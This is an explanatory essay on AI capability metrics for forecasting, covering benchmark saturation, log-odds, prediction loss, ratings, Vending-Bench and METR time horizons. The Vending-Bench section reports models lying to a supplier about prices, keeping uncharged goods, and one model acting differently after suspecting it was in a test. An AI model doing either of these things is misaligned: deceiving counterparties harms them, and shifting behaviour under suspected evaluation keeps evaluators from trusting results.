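# Capability metrics that do not saturate: measuring AI progress for forecasting

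## Why a percentage score is hard to extrapolate

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure and compare what AI models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or mathematics problems, and the usual score is a pass rate, the percentage of tasks that a model solves. Forecasters collect the scores of successive frontier models, meaning the most capable models at each date, and try to predict from the trend what models will be able to do in one year or in five.

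Pass rates are good for comparing models for a while, but rather bad for forecasting. A percentage cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, and in practice the limits are tighter. The floor is the score a model would get with no relevant ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from school to postgraduate level, each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get, which is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. Once the best models all score just under the ceiling, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years.

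Every benchmark therefore separates models only within a certain range of capability. Two mathematics tests in Epoch AI's data show how narrow that range can be. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a difficult American competition. GPT-4's ability fell somewhere in the wide gap between the two tests, so neither score measured it precisely. Twenty-nine months later, GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems, so that test also had little room left to measure further progress.

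### The curve behind the percentage

Exam designers have long had a way to describe this. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, puts test-takers and questions on one scale. Each test-taker has an ability (here, a capability), each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

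The right-hand side is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The slope, also called discrimination in testing, sets how sharply the chance climbs as capability passes the difficulty. Going from 5% to 95% takes an increase of about six units of capability with a slope of 1, and about three with a slope of 2.

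Statisticians can't observe capability or difficulty directly, so they estimate them by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the record of who solved what. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the formula's result, so the zero point is a convention. The size of the unit is also a convention. Epoch AI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale.

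Now suppose that a benchmark has a slope of 1, and that the best model's capability rises by exactly one unit every year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty. Progress could hardly be steadier. The scores look like this:

| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score | Straight line fitted to years 1–3 | Straight line fitted to years 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | | |
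| 2 | −2 | 12% | | |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | | |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 37% | |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 48% | |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 59% | 96% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 70% | 119% |

Capability rose by one unit every year, but the percentage score did not rise evenly. A forecaster who fits a line to the first three years expects 48% in year 5, sees 73%, and probably concludes that progress suddenly accelerated. A line fitted to the middle years predicts well for about a year, then gives 119%. A forecaster who sees only the later rise from 88% to 95% might wrongly conclude that progress has stalled.

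### Lost resolution near the ends

A score also gives a less precise estimate of capability at the flat ends of the curve, even though the score itself varies less there. A score on 100 tasks is a sample, so it would change a little on another 100 tasks of the same difficulty. The typical size of that change, the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n) for a true pass rate p on n tasks. On 100 tasks, it is 5 percentage points at a 50% score but only 1 point at 99%, so the high score looks more precise.

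A forecaster needs the error in capability, which is the error in the score divided by the steepness of the curve at that point. For a curve with a slope parameter of 1, the steepness is p(1−p), so the error in capability units is 1/√(n × p(1−p)). With 100 tasks, that is about 0.2 units at a score of 50%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. The errors at 5% and 1% are the same as those at 95% and 99%. One unit is one year of progress in the worked example, so a tester could place a model that scores 50% to within about ten weeks, but a model that scores 99% only to within a year either way. Measuring capability as precisely at 99% as 100 tasks do at 50% would take about 2,500 tasks.

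In November 2026, Google researchers found the top models near the ceiling on a test of deliberately easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top five models all score between 96% and 98% on single tries. When the researchers counted a success only if a model got all four tries within a family of related questions right, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Much of the wider spread is arithmetic, since 0.96 to the fourth power is 0.85 and 0.98 to the fourth power is 0.92, and the sampling error grows too. But the gaps between the models are real, and they matter to anyone who needs a model to be right every time.

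*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, defined as an index value of 0.7 or higher. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark divided by the standard error of that gap. It approaches 1 as the top models become statistically indistinguishable.

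That count depends heavily on how the index treats benchmark size. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions in the formula, so 10,000 questions count as 100. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed. The index also picks up clustering at any score level, including when all the models score 30% on a task none of them can do yet. The researchers call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation.

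Their comparisons between benchmarks are still useful. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, though the formula partly guarantees this, and older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference. That would surprise anyone who thinks leaked answers are the main cause of saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### Undoing the curve

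A forecaster can try to undo the S-shape by converting each score p to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p). This conversion is the inverse of the logistic function, so it turns the seven scores in the table into −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which form a straight line.

Gaps between models, measured in log-odds, sometimes stay about the same size on a harder test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models with scores on both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gap of one log-odds unit between two models on MMLU corresponded to a gap of 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro, while a gap of one percentage point corresponded to 1.31 points. Six models is a small sample, and the margin of error on the log-odds figure runs from 0.79 to 1.16, but log-odds seem better than percentages for extrapolating in a straight line.

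The conversion is exact, though, only if the curve runs from 0% to 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong official answer, the scores of ever better models approach 95% and their log-odds approach 2.94, so steady progress seems to flatten out. Guessing distorts the low end. With four answer options, the log-odds cannot settle below −1.10, and a model three units below the benchmark's difficulty gets −0.92 instead of −3. A forecaster who knows the floor and the ceiling can correct for both. The floor is usually easy to work out, but finding the ceiling requires auditing the questions, and even experts disagree about the answers.

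Converting scores to log-odds doesn't restore the lost resolution either. On a 100-task test, one more correct answer, from 98 to 99, adds 0.7 units, which is most of a year's progress in the worked example. A perfect score converts to infinity.

### One difficulty or many

A benchmark's designer has some control over where the test is most precise. In the calculation above, all 100 tasks had the same difficulty. If the designer instead spreads their difficulty evenly from five units below the midpoint to five units above it, the error in estimated capability at the midpoint grows from 0.2 units to 0.32, because most of the tasks are now too easy or too hard to provide much information. Further from the midpoint, the spread test has the smaller error. Three units above the midpoint, its error is 0.34 units, compared with 0.47 for the original test. Where a model would score 99% on the original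 test, the errors are 0.41 and 1.0 units respectively.

The spread test is also easier to extrapolate. Over the same seven years of steady progress, its scores are 21, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 79%, which is close to a straight line. Epoch AI finds both types among real benchmarks. Some have steep fitted curves, which suggest that they will saturate quickly, and others have shallow curves that separate models over a wider range.

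It is hard to spread a benchmark over a wide range of difficulty, partly because covering twice the range at the same resolution takes roughly twice as many tasks. The bigger obstacle is making the hardest tasks. The designer has to write tasks that no current model can solve, find people who can check the answers, and guess how much harder one task is than another before any model has solved either. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems in tiers of difficulty, is one attempt at this.

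### Humanity's Last Exam

Another attempt, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), collected the hardest questions that experts could supply. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. The organisers first tried each question on several leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. When the exam was released in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, at 8.0%, and GPT-4o scored 2.7%.

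The screening guaranteed that the first scores would be near zero, where they carry little information. Some of the points were luck, because a model that had failed a question during screening sometimes got it right on a later run, and about a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice. Phan and colleagues warned against reading much into small changes near zero. They also wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, although no model in their table reached 14%.

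In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The rise from 8% to 74.2% is a gain of 3.5 in log-odds over 22 months, though some of it may come from the tools rather than the model.

The room left above 74.2% depends on a ceiling that nobody knows exactly. After two rounds of audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. Not all of those answers are wrong, since the dissenting expert may have missed an obscure paper. But if all of them were, the ceiling would be near 85%, and Claude Fable 5.2 would already have about 88% of the points a model can earn with correct answers. Changing only this assumption about the answer key would move the model's position on the curve from 1.06 units above the midpoint, based on the raw score,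 to 1.96.

Refusals can also lower the maximum score a model can reach. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an earlier model in the same line declined 9% of the exam's questions because of Anthropic's protective policies, and still scored 53%, then the highest score on record. If a tester counts refusals as failures, a model that declines 9% of the questions cannot score above 91%, however capable it is.

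Trend lines often end because testers stop using a test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of an independent testing firm, now lists Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy evaluations and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The developers may have reasons other than saturation, but a forecaster who was tracking those tests still has no new scores to plot.

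### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

Forecasters have tried to predict percentage scores with money at stake. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley paid for a contest on Hypermind in which professional forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of competition problems with free-form answers, and the best model at the time scored 6.9% on it.

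Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first predictions with the results. Forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the actual score was 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions. However, progress on a test of robustness to manipulated images was slower than predicted.

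Some of this was bad luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts were due, and some was bad tooling, because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. But Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from a group called Samotsvety, which worked without that limit, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its prediction for 2026.

Converting the scores to log-odds would not have corrected the forecast, even though the starting score of 6.9% was on the flat part of the S-curve. The forecast rise from 6.9% to 12.7% is a gain of about 0.7 log-odds units, while the actual gain was 2.6. A single new system, Google's Minerva, accounted for nearly all of the actual gain. Because capability on those problems jumped, no change of scale would have produced a steady trend.

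The next round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of the forecast he published in July 2022. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but missed badly on MMLU again. MATH stood near 50% when the forecasters made these predictions, and a short extrapolation is safest in that part of the curve.

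In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best accuracy on the MATH benchmark to reach a little over 50% by the middle of 2025. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on Metaculus, resolved at 94.8% at the start of that year.

### What forecasters want from a measure

A five-year forecast needs a scale with enough range to measure both today's models and those of five years from now. A benchmark that saturates in one to three years cannot provide that on its own.

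Within that range, the metric has to be fine-grained enough to distinguish one model generation from the next. Otherwise a forecaster has to wait years to learn whether the trend has changed, and by then the answer is of little use for forecasting.

The unit should also have a practical meaning. A prediction of 95% on MATH is precise and checkable, but readers can't tell from it what a model with that score could do for an engineer or a laboratory. Log-odds are even harder to interpret. Time horizons, which measure capability by the length of task a model can complete, are popular in large part because their unit is easy to picture.

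The last requirement is a stable trend, without which the other three are of little use for prediction. The most convenient trend is exponential growth, in which the time a quantity takes to double (its doubling time) is constant, so a forecaster can extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart. MATH scores showed no stable trend in either percentages or log-odds. The trend also has to come from the models themselves. Costa stresses that a score depends on the benchmark version, prompt, computing budget and grader as well as the model, so if these conditions change between results, a smooth trend may partly reflect those changes.

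## Scores that are continuous by construction: partial credit, prediction loss, ratings and money

Pass rates follow an S-curve because they count tasks that a model either passes or fails. Some measures are continuous from the start, so they don't need converting to log-odds. A grader can give marks for parts of an answer, a developer can record how well a model predicts text, judges can compare two models directly, and a simulation can measure how much money a business has at the end of the year. A forecaster still has to check that each score has enough range, picks up small differences, means something in practice and follows a stable trend.

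### Partial credit and sudden abilities

In the early 2020s, sudden jumps in scores seemed to be a basic property of language models. On some tasks, such as arithmetic with long numbers, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply at some size. Researchers called these emergent abilities. They are hard to forecast because a score that stays at zero doesn't indicate that a jump is coming.

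Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness of emergent abilities comes from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and is marked correct only if every step is right. If errors at each step are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Whole answers correct, 10 steps | Whole answers correct, 100 steps |
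|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 80% | 11% | about 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per step climbs steadily from 50% to 95% seems to make no progress on a 100-step task. Small test sets make this worse. At 50% per step, a model answers about one in a thousand ten-step questions correctly, so a test with 100 questions will show no successes nine times out of ten.

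"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, and the jumps in its scores became smooth curves. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

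This is convincing about the scoring rules, but it helps forecasters less than it first seems to, because people usually need the whole answer to be correct. To predict whole-answer accuracy from per-step accuracy, a forecaster has to know the number of steps and whether their errors are independent. At 90% accuracy per step, a ten-step answer is correct 35% of the time if errors are independent, but 90% of the time if one misunderstanding spoils all ten steps together. A model that checks its own work would also do better than the calculation for independent errors suggests.

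Du and colleagues (2024) later found sudden changes that partial credit doesn't remove. They plotted task scores against prediction loss, a model's average error in predicting unseen text. On some tasks, models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring rules. They concluded that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict every ability of models with lower loss. To predict such abilities, a forecaster needs to know where the threshold is before any model has crossed it.

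Schaeffer, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) examined why loss follows predictable trends while multiple-choice scores often don't. They attribute the difference to the probability the model gives to the wrong options, which also affects the score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 35%. It picks that answer if the three wrong options have 22%, 22% and 21%, but gets the question wrong if one of them has 45%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the other 65% is divided, as well as the 35%.

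For forecasting, partial credit is most useful as an early sign of progress on tasks that models can't yet finish, where whole-answer scores are all near zero. Near the top of the scale, partial-credit scores have less room to rise than whole-answer scores. An increase from 99% to 99.9% per step looks negligible, but it raises the success rate on 100-step tasks from 37% to 90%.

### Prediction loss

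Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers can then measure how well the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

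loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens predicted. A token the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, one it gave 10% adds 2.30, and one it gave 99% adds 0.01. Researchers also call the average "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity". Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the average loss is the same as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

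Loss is a fine-grained measure because every token contributes. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 2, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of only 0.002. Loss can't reach zero, because even a perfect predictor couldn't know which name a programmer will choose for a variable, and nobody knows how far above zero the minimum is. In the usual scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, loss approaches this minimum, but each doubling of computing power lowers it by less than the one before.

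Developers rarely publish these numbers for their best models, but OpenAI did so in November 2026, for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. He argued that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The following table shows OpenAI's loss figures, as given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle columns convert them to perplexity and to the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the actual next token.

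| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | further transformative capabilities expected |

The third column rises only from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and a model that does new mathematics, so it would be hard to guess the difference in capability from the numbers. Most tokens in a computer program are easy to predict, so a large improvement on the few hard ones barely changes the average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore based on little except the pattern so far.

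### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

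Loss fell unevenly over the period that the slow line covers. At 0.022 a year, it would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and the break, less than the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came almost three years apart. An exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model whose loss was similar to GPT-5.5's. Otherwise, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

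That history suggests a less dramatic explanation for the break, which the LessWrong user gw calls the null hypothesis to beat (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used computing power it had already built up. The fast decline would end once the backlog was gone.

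Forecasters who disagree about this will make very different predictions. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of OpenAI's "transformative" range, takes about five months at the rate since February 2026, a little over a year at the average rate from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model (roughly 0.06 a year), and a little over three years at the earlier rate. The backlog explanation makes the average rate look like the best guess, but with so few models since the break, the faster rate is also possible.

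Anthropic's data give the backlog explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Under the backlog explanation, a company that hadn't stalled would have less catching up to do. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels can't be compared.

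There are also doubts about the measurement itself. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code and acknowledges that the set is small. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this but doesn't rule it out. A developer can also lower a model's loss on code by adding code to the training mix, without making the model better at anything else.

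Another possible problem is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 225 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected switch would understate OpenAI's progress before 2026 and make the later break look sharper. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the problem.

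### Why benchmark indices did not break

If pretraining had suddenly become much more productive, one might expect benchmark results to improve faster too. METR looked for such an acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and in its own similar index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which it uses in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Neither index has a break in its trend in early 2026.

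Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation for the gap between perplexity and capability measures for OpenAI's models, which METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published on December 5, 2026. They suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text, which loss measures, and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning through a problem before answering. ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The balance between the two has also varied across OpenAI's models over time.

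The idea fits earlier results. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for the first part of that period. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards successful answers, greatly improved capabilities but hardly changed loss. OpenAI also found that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

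The explanation for 2026 is less complete. Loss began falling several times faster, but the indices stayed on trend. If both kinds of progress feed into the indices, gains in the use of output tokens must have slowed at about the same time, and by about enough to offset the faster fall in loss. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence. Alternatively, developers may not yet have turned the better base models into better finished ones. METR could test its explanation by limiting all the models to short answers, since the break should then show up in their benchmark scores. METR published the idea as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

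Loss has excellent resolution and a long range, but its unit has little practical meaning and its trend has just broken. It also does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which account for much of recent progress. Loss is best for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, the use Kaplan recommends.

### Ratings from direct comparisons

Ratings avoid the need for a fixed set of tasks by comparing models with each other. On the website Arena, for instance, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The standard way to turn such votes into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength, s:

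chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Elo ratings, which chess players use, are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, with R = 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A rating lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. This is the logistic curve again, with the opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty. In chess, each player's rating changes after a game by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and expected results. If K is 32, a player with a 76% chance of winning gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. Testers with a full record of votes usually fit all the ratings at once instead, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

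If one model has twice the Bradley–Terry strength of another, its odds of beating any given opponent are twice as high. This always corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points. Ratios of Elo ratings are meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary, so a model rated 1,500 isn't 25% better than one rated 1,200.

Even the exact ratio measures only how often one side wins, not the size of its advantage. A runner who is reliably 2% faster than a rival might win 99 races out of 100, which gives odds of 99 to 1. The less luck a contest involves, the more often a small advantage wins. In a vote between two chatbot answers, luck includes the voter's taste and which question came up.

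Ratings have no fixed maximum, which makes them attractive for long forecasts. If each new model beats the last one 64% of the time, the rating rises by 100 points per generation. After ten generations, the newest model should beat the first about 316 times for every loss. Testers can't easily check this directly, because such lopsided contests provide little information about the size of the gap. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of the rating gap is about 11 points when the models are evenly matched and about 55 points when one model wins 99% of the votes. Long rating scales therefore rely on chains of comparisons between models of similar strength.

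Voters' ability to judge answers can also limit the range of ratings. If two models write proofs that voters cannot follow, the votes may split evenly even though only one proof is correct. The rating gap then disappears, much as scores bunch together on a saturated benchmark. You also can't infer from a rating whether a model can do a particular job. Ratings are useful for finding out which model people prefer this month, but I would not trust a five-year forecast made from them alone.

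### A test scored in dollars

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, puts each model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year, with $500 to start. The score is the model's bank balance at the end. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay.

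In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over its runs, give or take $1,074. Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the successive record holders and found a rise of $822 a month. Astra's margin of error therefore equals about 1.3 months of progress, which is good resolution for a test with so few runs. If the line continued, the record would double in 19 months.

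A trend through record holders leaves out quite a few new models that failed to break the record. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected that it was in a test and remembered reading the paper about it. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low score probably reflects this caution more than a lack of business ability.

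Some models also made part of their money dishonestly. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not been charged for. Two models with equal balances may therefore have earned them through different mixtures of skill and misconduct. But cheating isn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs found that the highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, never lied.

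The bank balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees shrinks Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol, which earned $14,428, from $1,087 to $381. A July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham, listed on METR's *Notes* page, covers metrics that deal with this problem by tracking how an agent's performance changes with spending.

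A score in dollars has no 100% mark, but profit still has a maximum because the simulated customers will buy only so many drinks and snacks. Simulated profit measures how well a model did under this simulator's rules, and connecting it with profits in a real shop would take a separate study.

### A test scored in speed

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest that began in May 2024, measures how quickly people can train a language model to a given level of capability. Contestants train a small model with 124 million parameters until its prediction loss on a fixed set of web text reaches 3.28, and the shortest time on eight standard AI chips wins. The first record was 45 minutes. By January 2025 contestants had cut it to just under three minutes, a speed-up of about 15 times.

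A speed-up is easy to understand, and halving the time means the same thing at 40 minutes as at four. The trend is irregular, though, because records come in bursts. Each contestant builds on the previous record, so the total speed-up reflects the whole community's work and can't serve as a score for one AI model. By 2026 AI agents were contributing too, and METR's *Notes* page lists an April analysis that separates their contributions from those of people.

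That separation is hard in practice. An agent may have learned an idea from its training data instead of discovering it, and the list of records doesn't include failed attempts. Improvements to such a small model may also be useless for the largest ones. The contest is good evidence that training methods are improving, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement comes from AI.

### Real money as a summary

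Some people argue that economic quantities are the least bad summary of AI progress. It is easier to see why a doubling of unemployment or a large rise in wages matters than why a certain score on any capability scale does. The amount customers pay for a better model also gives some idea of how much they value the improvement, which no test score can. If AI transforms the world, the change should show up in the economy at some point along the way.

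I find this persuasive for judging the effects of AI, but less so for forecasting its capabilities. Economic data have plenty of range and the clearest units of any measure here, but they are slow and coarse. Companies may take years to build products around an ability that models already have, and by then several new generations of models may have appeared. If competition makes a useful service nearly free, people benefit more while the companies' revenue falls. Revenue can also rise without any change in a company's models, because the company subsidised its customers or signed one large contract.

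## Time horizons: measuring tasks by how long they take people

Working time is a unit everyone understands, and testers can measure it without waiting for companies to build products. METR uses it to express a model's capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones.

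METR published the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues). METR timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, tested AI models on the same tasks, and calculated a time horizon for each model.

### Timing people and testing models

The tasks have to cover a huge range of lengths, so METR combined three sets, with 170 tasks in total.

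| Task set | Tasks | Time for a person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a program that does it (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that trains a language model run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour (8 hours) |

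The longer HCAST tasks are small projects. One that takes people about eight hours requires a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies on past data. METR wrote the much easier SWAA tasks to measure older models. GPT-3 failed every task in the other two sets, so without SWAA it would have had no measurable horizon.

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the models. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds of overhead, which is longer than a two-second task itself takes. Altogether, METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR had no usable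 human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long each would take.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, so one very slow person would raise an ordinary average a lot. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that ordinary averages would make task lengths about 25% longer.

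In RE-Bench, each person had eight hours to get the best score they could on a task, so METR counts all seven tasks as eight hours long. A model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. People often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise or giving up early to move on to better-paying work. But leaving failures out probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

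Each model then tries each task about eight times (six in METR's more recent tests). It uses a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and METR sets a pass mark for tasks with partial credit. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by cheating.

Some tasks are variants of each other, such as crosswords of different sizes. To stop these from dominating the result, METR gives each task in a group of n a weight of 1/√n. Nine variants of one puzzle therefore count as three tasks.

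### From success rates to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

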